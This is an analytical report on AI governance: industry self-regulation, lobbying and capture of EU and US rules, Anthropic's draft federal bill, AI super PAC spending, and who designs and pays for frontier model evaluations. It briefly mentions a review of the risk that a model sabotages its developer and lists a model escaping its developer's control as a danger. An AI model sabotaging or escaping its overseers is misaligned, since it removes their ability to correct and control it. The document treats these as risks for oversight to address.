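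The most favorable evidence concerns ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. The two studies that the review considers most systematic both found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. This seems to conflict with the results for Responsible Care, which modeled its certification on ISO 14001. The results may differ because facilities that seek certification are already keen to improve, while Responsible Care required it of every member. If so, an audit might help outsiders identify careful companies without improving the others.

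King draws a similar lesson from his research. According to the Tuck School of Business, he thinks effective programs discipline their members with the help of outside pressure or the threat of regulation, evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, and give members a forum for updating the rules as circumstances change. AI companies already have such a forum in the Frontier Model Forum, but they mostly lack the other two features.

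### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

The table compares three of the voluntary arrangements with frontier AI on four conditions that may explain why guidance worked better in some industries.

| Condition | Responsible Care | Carmakers' promise | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | No: 130 to 160 members in the 1990s, and far more firms outside | Fairly: ACEA's members sold about four-fifths of new cars | Yes, and all of them joined | Yes at the frontier, but some developers stay outside |
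| Shared reputation | Strong | Weaker, since buyers compare brands | Very strong | Partial |
| Measurable outcomes | Yes, from a federal inventory | Yes, but only in laboratory tests | Partly: plant performance, but accidents are rare | Very few |
| Regulator in reserve | Not for the codes themselves | A possible future law | Yes, with power to close a plant | In the EU and some states; weak at US federal level |

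Having few firms helps because each can watch the others and a large firm gains enough from the industry's good name to bear some of the burden alone. The carmakers show that having few firms is not enough. AI meets this condition fairly well, but a careless developer outside the White House accord could undo much of the benefit of its signers' restraint.

A shared reputation gives companies a reason to start a self-regulation program but not necessarily to carry it out. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes appear in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each firm can then benefit from the better reputation while leaving the work to others. King and Lenox add that a trade association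 can protect a reputation by changing what people think instead of what companies do. AI companies share a reputation to some extent, and the incidents of summer 2026 involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. But they also compete to look safer than each other, so one company's failure can help its rivals.

Measurable outcomes are what AI safety lacks most. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a separate federal law made chemical plants report their emissions, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. No equivalent data exist for the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon. Researchers' scores of AI companies mostly measure what the companies publish, which is like counting a chemical firm's procedures instead of measuring its emissions. Incident reports will help where companies notice their incidents, but catastrophes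 are too rare for even perfect reports to show which companies are careful about preventing them.

Having a regulator that can step in seems to matter most, although INPO is the only clear success in the table and one case cannot prove it. The EU's AI Office could play the NRC's role for companies that sell in Europe, since it can restrict a model's access to the market. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would give the US government a similar power. At present, an American auditor working under the White House accord can report a serious danger to the company's board, but the accord gives no agency the power to act on the warning.

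Nuclear power also differs from AI in other ways. Reactor technology changed slowly, so operators could apply lessons from one plant's mistakes at other plants for decades, whereas a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. A reactor accident also destroys an asset worth billions and may lead to the closure of other plants, which gives every operator a strong selfish reason to be careful. But if a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the developer still has the model and can keep selling it.

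## How companies and lobbies shape the rules

Chemical companies wrote their own Responsible Care codes. AI companies also influence the rules that apply to them by advising officials, commenting on proposed rules, helping draft codes and standards, proposing bills and funding election campaigns. Some of this helps officials, who need to understand the technology they regulate.

Industry influence is regulatory capture only when it produces a rule that serves the industry at the public's expense. A critic who alleges capture therefore has to show that the rule is bad for the public and that industry influence produced it. Showing that a rule is bad for the public is hard because people disagree about what AI regulation is for. In 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, experts named 14 goals for it. Showing that influence produced the rule is even harder because so much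 lobbying happens in private.

### What policy experts report

Kevin Wei and three co-authors held those interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke mostly to people in the United States, including congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each expert saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

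| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Offering a company's own safety policy as a model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Funding university research |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians who want to be close to a famous executive |
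| Influence through the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund like-minded candidates |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 | Delaying the work of a standards body |
| Information overload | 1 | A large number of industry comments on a federal guide to AI risk |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials discuss, often before anyone has proposed a rule. One AI ethics researcher complained that police and military uses were ignored because of the attention paid to text and image generation. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they know far more than officials do. The staffer compared arguing with them there to disputing the military's statistics with the military.

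Most of the experts feared too little regulation rather than too much. They worried about weak requirements, exemptions for particular companies, and laws that put duties on the businesses that use a model instead of the developer that built it. Two independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Only three experts discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three thought legal barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

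Most did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They spoke before any American law on frontier AI existed, so their judgement is weak evidence about the laws of 2025 and 2026.

The interviews are good evidence that people close to the process see these channels in use, but weak evidence of how much each channel changes policy. An expert who picks agenda-setting from a list has not measured its effect, and the sample was neither random nor large. Company staff might have described the same dinners as a chance to explain a new technology.

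### What commenters tell regulators

If regulators depend on the dominant companies for expertise, as Dickinson argues, those companies should supply them with much more technical evidence than anyone else does. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on written comments, which US agencies generally must invite and consider before issuing a rule.

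The researchers collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments, mainly by dropping those shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns. A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited. The table shows how many sources each group cited for every source a business cited in a comment of the same length.

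| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 |
| Civil society organizations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A typical business comment cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so some of the industry's best-documented arguments probably reach regulators through these associations.

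Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. More than half of commenters did so at least once, but 38 organizations accounted for 55 percent of these citations. They included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. When businesses cited themselves, 64 percent of the citations were to papers that had not passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

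Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators with information. That seems right for public comments, but a company that can brief an official in private has less need to put its best evidence in a public file. Tran and colleagues also did not measure what regulators did with the comments. The earlier research they review is mixed. Some studies found that businesses influence final rules more than other groups do, but Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text.

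The paper's title calls civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen the choices open to policymakers, because these groups cite many kinds of sources. The data don't fully support this label, since a campaign group can cite fifty varied sources in support of one option. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which options a comment favored.

### Safety research as an argument against law

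In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine companies' public arguments and who benefits from them. They argue that companies use protective technologies to weaken oversight. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing its content, either of which can reduce the law's burden on a company.

Companies can avoid some legal obligations through the way they handle data. A messaging service that encrypts messages so that it cannot read them also avoids the cost of answering subpoenas for them. Decentralized training methods, which process data where it is stored, can help a developer argue that it never collected the data. Computer-generated, or synthetic, data may fall outside privacy law because it describes no real person. Adobe promoted its image generator Firefly as safe from copyright claims, although as much as 14 percent of its training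 data may have come from Midjourney, a rival generator trained on real images.

The examples of changing the law are closer to AI safety. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that such software is important to innovation, and the final act included a limited exemption. Companies also say that techniques in which one AI system supervises another provide safety without human involvement. Yew and Judge say this description hides the workers AI depends on and makes it harder to decide who is liable when something goes wrong.

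Their most important example is the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. Companies present these evaluations as rigorous enough to support their voluntary safety frameworks, but they also call the science of evaluation "nascent" and give this as a reason to delay binding rules. Writing in 2024 about SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes the related complaint that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 as hard as they could, although the bill would have required only basic documentation and review from the largest companies.

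The strongest reply is that the companies may be right that the science is immature, even if saying so serves their interests. Schuett and colleagues also thought that many safety practices were immature, and they concluded that governments should start with broad, mandatory principles. Immature science is therefore a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but it does little to justify having no legal duties. Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies fail to protect anyone.

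Later events also fit their thesis poorly. California turned voluntary safety frameworks into documents that the state can enforce. OpenAI's own assessment of GPT-6 Astra gave the public an official reason to worry about the model. A company that invests in testing can therefore give its critics evidence and legislators a template. Public statements can show that an argument is convenient for a company, but they can't show that it persuaded any legislator.

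For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news articles published around large international AI events for 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. They found methods similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The comparison is useful for recognizing a tactic, but journalists report only the influence they can see, and two industries can use the same tactic with different success.

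### The drafting of the EU code

The EU's code of practice can be examined more closely because its drafters published successive versions. In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 experts to lead the work. They ran four working groups with around 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and universities. The third draft was the last one open to comments, and the experts then finished the text on their own. The final version was due in May 2025 and came out that July.

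Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, say this open process hid a more exclusive one. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, draws on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* relays the report's claim that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access to the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quotes the report's conclusion that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages". She also reports that the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the code.

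Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the same two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. That month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies special access as the drafting neared its end.

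The industry was unhappy too. Twelve associations of digital companies called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction" and wanted lighter reporting duties, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Project DISCO, a technology-industry site, complained that the drafting had gone wrong early on. Complaints from both sides do not prove that a text is fair, since each side has a reason to complain about any draft.

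A better test is to trace how one duty, outside testing, changed after the first draft's vague wording. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Küsters found the third draft still unclear about the role of outside evaluations and warned that the code might merely legitimize what companies already did. The final text required outside testing, with the two exemptions described earlier.

Those exemptions may be a concession to industry. Even so, the final duty is clearer than the one Küsters criticized, and it remained in the text after the weeks in which a few companies allegedly had special access. This is only one duty, and the companies may have had more success elsewhere. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council, which took part in the drafting, repeats the campaigners' claim that lobbying weakened protection against structural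 bias. The final code still contained five copyright measures, including a commitment to respect website owners' restrictions on automated copying (EPRS (2025)). xAI declined to sign the copyright chapter, presumably because it considered it a burden.

The companies also had power over the code that lists of meetings don't show, because signing is voluntary and the drafters knew that a code no large developer signed would be of little use. The companies had less power over the AI Act, the law behind the code. They pressed the Commission to delay enforcing it, and the Commission refused, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The Commission later agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, but not those for general-purpose models.

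### Who sits on the standards committees

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for much of the technical detail for high-risk systems and have a joint committee on AI. National standards bodies send experts to the committee, who can come from companies, consultancies, universities, public agencies or civil society. The committee's decisions matter because a system that conforms to a standard accepted by the Commission is presumed to meet the act's requirements.

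Taking part in standards bodies requires years of meetings and considerable technical knowledge. Large companies can pay employees to do it, while a small charity may struggle to send anyone. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that having too many industry members could make it easier for industry to capture these bodies. Another suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing the committees' work, but this was one anonymous person's suspicion.

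The committee's drafts and votes would be stronger evidence of company influence than a count of members by employer, if they showed that company experts removed a requirement over the objections of others. A count would not settle the question, because engineers from rival companies may disagree with each other, and knowing a consultant's employer reveals little about the consultant's clients.

### A bill by a company it would bind

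In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft federal law on frontier AI. The draft turns a framework the company published in June into legal text. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the draft as an early, private text and one of several competing proposals.

Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it to the department. The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

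| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Every developer training a model above a computing threshold, with more duties for larger companies |
| Danger that justifies blocking a model | A foreseeable risk in the near future of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Present or impending risk of at least $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries |
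| Source of the danger | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control | Not limited to three sources |
| Who can block it | A federal judge in Washington, at the Department of Commerce's request | The secretary of commerce, with a hearing and court review afterwards |
| State laws | Overrides some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Overrides state duties on the same subjects |

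The proposals differ mainly in whether the government can stop a model before defending its decision. The FRONTIER Act would allow this. Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge first, while the model remained in use, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Anthropic's approach protects developers from a hasty or politically motivated order, but it could delay action in an emergency. The draft would apparently not cover a chemical weapon unless the danger also fell under one of its three listed sources, although Anthropic's own safeguards cover chemical weapons.

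The draft bill exempts small firms and would bind only Anthropic and its largest rivals. It therefore does not fit the simplest form of the public-choice argument, which would expect a bill like this to entrench its author.

More plausibly, a large company may want the law to copy its existing practices so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up, as the former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study suggested. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and risk reports, so the draft would require less change from it than from a company such as xAI. By overriding state laws, the draft would also spare Anthropic some stricter state duties, now or in the future.

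However, the draft would take some decisions away from Anthropic. The company now decides how to respond when an outside evaluator finds a danger, but under the draft the evaluator would have to tell the government. Anthropic's experience with its pledge to pause also gives it an honest reason to want a law that binds its rivals too.

A sincere company or a calculating one could have written this draft. Anthropic's motives would be easier to judge if Congress offered it the draft's duties without the benefits, for instance by letting states keep stricter laws, as Trahan has proposed for the FRONTIER Act. Amodei's earlier objection to SB 1047 doesn't settle his motives either, because he opposed legislating "too prescriptively" and the draft mostly leaves developers to write their own safety plans.

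### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the November 2026 midterms. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit, and most of the donor details come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

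| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main named donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time of the count | 10 of 17 |

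Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections. An independent tracker counted $79 million of AI super PAC spending, far less than the two networks' combined total of about $117 million. The tracker covered only House and Senate seats, which may explain part of the gap, since Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on Florida's governor's race.

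The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for light regulation. Leading the Future also lost some support over the fight. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman dropped plans to give it a second $25 million, and another major donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

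Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. It spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost a competitive race. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Public First won a smaller share of its races but helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state AI law.

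### What access and spending prove

The AI industry has extensive access to lawmakers. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. That year, 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with AI companies or their associations. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* estimates that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025.

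None of these figures shows whether the spending changed policy. Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, so a friendly vote may have the same cause as the donation. Companies also lobby hardest when they are losing, so heavy spending can be a sign of weakness. Some politicians accept support without adopting their donors' positions. Byron Donalds won the Florida governorship with Leading the Future's support and came out in favor of state AI regulation that the group's donors oppose. To prove influence, researchers would need to show what a lawmaker or agency planned before the lobbying and what changed afterwards.

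Totals for "the industry" also combine money from opposing sides. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's president funded rival networks, and OpenAI staff objected to their president's donations. Companies that build models and businesses that use them each want the other to carry the legal duties. Trade associations can hide such disputes. One researcher told Wei and colleagues that governments defer to an apparent industry consensus, and two European experts said the largest members have more control over what associations say.

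Public First also has the harder task, because it wants a new law. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. It then needs the president's signature. Opponents of regulation can succeed with a minority of senators or a president willing to veto, so equal spending by the two sides would still favor them.

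## Who chooses and pays for evaluations and safety research

Most laws on frontier AI require developers to assess catastrophic risks but don't name the tests they must run, so someone else has to choose them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a company's network. Company safety frameworks, the Seoul commitments and the EU's AI Act all rely on evaluations, so whoever designs the tests decides part of what these documents require.

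### Six decisions behind an evaluation

Developers influence all six decisions that people have to make before a test can become a norm: which risk to test, how the test works, who pays for it, who gets access to the model, which result counts as a pass, and what the public learns.

In July 2024, Anthropic began paying outside organizations to build new evaluations. It particularly wanted tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, improve weapons of mass destruction or manipulate people, according to *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*. It also invited work on bias, scientific research and conversation in several languages. Outsiders designed the tests, but Anthropic chose the priorities and judged the applications. Two years later, the company's draft federal law included biological weapons and cyberattacks among the dangers. Many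 governments worried about these dangers anyway, so the overlap does not show that Anthropic's money set the agenda.

Developers usually decide who gets access to evaluate their models, but they have less control in the EU. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) identify three parties that can run evaluations under the AI Act: the developer, the AI Office, and independent experts appointed by the AI Office. Developers cannot replace these experts with evaluators of their own choosing.

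Developers also set most of the thresholds for passing, in their own frameworks. When Paskov and colleagues wrote, no standards existed for judging the quality of an evaluation. They wanted a task force of independent researchers, housed in the EU's institutions, to write such standards and keep them current. In their view, a good evaluation gives a result that is correct under test conditions and also holds outside them. Other researchers should be able to reproduce the result and run the same test on their own systems.

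Existing tests were often inadequate. Small changes in the wording of a question can noticeably change a model's score. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would produce harmful content, but the result was a poor measure of the real danger because anyone can cheaply remove such a model's safeguards by training it further. A developer that controls the details of a test could therefore pass it without falsifying anything.

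### One review from start to finish

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that one of its own models would commit sabotage. Anthropic chose which risk to assess and asked METR for the review. METR added some evidence of its own, but it had not collected that evidence for the review. It had already estimated the length of the software tasks that several Claude models could complete.

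METR (2025) describes three kinds of non-public evidence from Anthropic: existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with important employees. METR tried to mark where this evidence affected its conclusions, so readers can tell where they have to trust METR. METR had to trust that Anthropic's staff were telling the truth.

Anthropic proposed a judgement of the risk, and METR considered whether the evidence supported it. No law or standard set a pass mark. METR then published its review on its own website.

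METR raises its own funds, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes its statement that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had given it non-public access and free computing credits during earlier, informal trials. Even an evaluator that refuses a company's money can depend on that company's goodwill for the access it needs to do evaluations.

### Evaluators with desks at the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to admitting a team of "embedded" outside evaluators with ongoing access like an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). They would check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the access as permanent. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also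 admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

When they negotiated the details, however, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, Reuters reported in October. Anthropic then became more open, according to a later Reuters story carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams.

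The table compares this arrangement with the 2025 review.

| Decision | METR's 2025 review | METR's embedded team |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk to examine | Anthropic | Largely METR, within Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| How to examine it | Anthropic wrote the assessment; METR questioned it | METR, using internal systems |
| Who pays | METR raised its own funds | Anthropic supplies offices and hardware; its criteria rule out financial dependence |
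| What access to give | Documents, written answers and interviews | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| What counts as a pass | No outside standard | No outside standard |
| What to publish | METR published its own review | METR; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |

The right to publish is probably the biggest gain. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what the company removed. Anthropic can redact only material that falls into categories fixed in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

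Anthropic's concern about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models in one and probed METR's systems in the other. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the third. Evaluators in the first and lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier while it reviews what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterward. Any evaluator in that position would have a reason to avoid annoying the company, though nothing suggests that SecureBio has softened its findings.

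Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says a team of that size "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects it to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. His company sells security services, so he has some interest in larger audits, but the concern is plausible.

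Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Anthropic could also end the arrangement without breaking any statute, although doing so just after a critical report would look terrible.

Legislation could remove that choice. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators be one of five principles for a federal law. Whether such a law would make evaluators much more independent depends on who appoints them. If the developer still appointed them, it would have to admit somebody but could choose the least troublesome candidate.

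### Who hires and fires under California's new laws

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate outside evaluators. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors who check whether companies' controls comply with state law. Neither law requires developers to hire an evaluator, though Illinois law does.

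| Question | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which evaluators qualify? | The agency, under criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Auditors register with the agency, and from January 1, 2029 nobody may do these audits without registering |
| Who appoints the evaluator for a particular job? | The company, if it wants one | The company |
| Who pays? | The company may, at market rates that do not depend on the result | The company may, if the fee is reasonable |
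| Who can dismiss the evaluator? | The agency can suspend or end its designation; the company can hire somebody else | The agency can remove it from the register; the company can hire somebody else |
| Who sees the findings? | The law requires no publication | The auditor must give its report to the company |

These answers come from the enacted texts, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Neither law restricts a company's freedom to replace an evaluator after a bad report, so a strict evaluator could keep its official status but lose all its customers. The state could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators to companies or fixing their terms of service.

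Both laws set useful minimum standards. Under AB 1405, auditors may not check their own work, and nobody may negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An audit firm may not assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Auditors must also report any material gaps in the evidence or access they received, so readers can at least see when a company has withheld information. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who report misconduct. But legislators dropped a stricter provision that would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, so an auditor can still hope for such a job while writing the report.

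Legislators cut SB 813 back much more before it became law. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify individual models as safe. Legislators dropped this certification along with the liability protection, which was only a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could try to disprove. The office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the result a voluntary framework.

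SB 813 lets AI companies help shape the standards that evaluators will judge them against. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it must consult consumer, labor and civil society groups only "as appropriate". Engineers know what a test can realistically measure, and rivals may expose each other's self-serving suggestions, but they might also agree on a standard that suits them all.

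Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If California later requires audits, it will already have a register and some qualified evaluators. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices.

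### Honest answers to convenient questions

Independence rules protect the answer to a question. They do much less about who chose it.

An evaluator gives a biased answer if it finds a danger and plays it down, or picks a method that is likely to miss it. Another evaluator with the same access can detect this by repeating the test. A biased choice of question is harder to detect, because every published result may be accurate. Suppose a company commissions ten excellent tests of whether its model can help build a weapon, but none of whether its chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it. Repeating those tests would not reveal that the company never tested for dependence.

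AB 1405 has the same limit. An auditor must list anything within the scope of the audit that it did not assess, but it does not have to list what the scope left out. The company and its auditor can therefore agree on a narrow scope and still describe it honestly.

An answer can be correct even if someone chose the question out of self-interest. METR's conclusions about sabotage, for example, could be correct even though Anthropic chose the subject. To correct a biased selection of questions, a public funder or regulator has to commission the missing work, or outsiders need enough access to choose their own subjects. METR's embedded team now has some freedom to do so.

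### What companies and researchers study

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) tried to measure which questions get asked. They argue that AI companies and technical researchers overlook addiction and deskilling (the loss of abilities that people stop practicing), two risks of relying too heavily on AI systems.

They first searched technical reports and similar documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025. The documents covered discrimination and hate speech from the start, and harmful content and malicious use from early on. They gave more attention to cyberattacks and weapons in the last two years. The companies said much less about deskilling and addiction.

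They then searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the main AI conferences. Of around 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000, or about 12 percent, concerned AI safety, up from roughly 600 in 2022. Only ten of the 2025 papers dealt with threats to thinking or mental health. The search found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

The two most popular safety subjects at the conferences were false or misleading information and discrimination, both present harms. Malicious use, which includes biological weapons and cyberattacks, came third with far fewer papers. False information was also the leading subject at a separate conference on fairness and accountability. These counts do not support the common complaint that catastrophic risks crowd out present harms.

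Companies may also lose revenue by fixing the neglected harms. They gain from fixing a chatbot that invents facts, because it is failing at its job, but a person may become dependent on a chatbot that works very well. Chalkidis and Søgaard similarly note that developers have no apparent economic reason to encourage people to use their products less.

The study's keyword search misses papers that discuss dependence in other words, and it counts a brief mention in a company's report as attention even if the company did no testing. The five areas it compares also leave out loss of control over AI systems, a central concern for many people who worry about catastrophe. Most importantly, a small number of papers on a subject does not prove that the subject deserves more.

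Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the pattern:

- Companies have to comply with laws on matters such as discrimination and illegal content.
- They profit from products that customers trust and find comfortable to use.
- Some harms are easier to identify, since a violent image is visible at once and lost skill is not.
- Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick, publishable progress.
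- University researchers follow industry, which has more money, computing power and talent.

They concede that the whole list rests heavily on their own perception. Only the fifth item is a claim about industry capturing academic research, and the first four could produce much the same pattern even if no university took company money. Comparing what researchers study before and after they receive such funding could test the fifth. The experts Wei and his co-authors interviewed often named university funding as a channel of industry influence, but that study did not measure its effects either.

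Spending is even harder to count than papers, because companies rarely publish what they spend on safety research. Outside the companies, philanthropists are major funders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was for years the largest philanthropic funder in the field, and its AI program concentrates on catastrophic risks. Its choices matter greatly to small organizations with few other sources of income. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for work on subjects such as dangerous capabilities and AI systems that improve themselves. That is a large sum for a nonprofit, but only about 2 percent of what a developer that just qualifies as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act would spend on AI in an average year.

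### Governments change the subject

Governments could fund research on questions that companies avoid, but they have their own priorities. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes had broad missions to develop tests of advanced AI, according to Paskov and colleagues. Both governments narrowed those missions in 2025.

In February of that year, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious security risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center was to address demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, examine foreign AI systems, and help American companies resist what the department considered burdensome regulation abroad.

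These changes gave severe security threats priority over harms such as discrimination, and no company needed to pay for that result. National security is a normal government responsibility, and intelligence agencies know things about weapons that companies do not. But the American center also acquired a commercial purpose, which is in tension with testing the companies it is meant to help. It may be tempted to look harder for flaws in Chinese models than in American ones, even if each test it publishes is accurate.

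### Catastrophic risks or present harms

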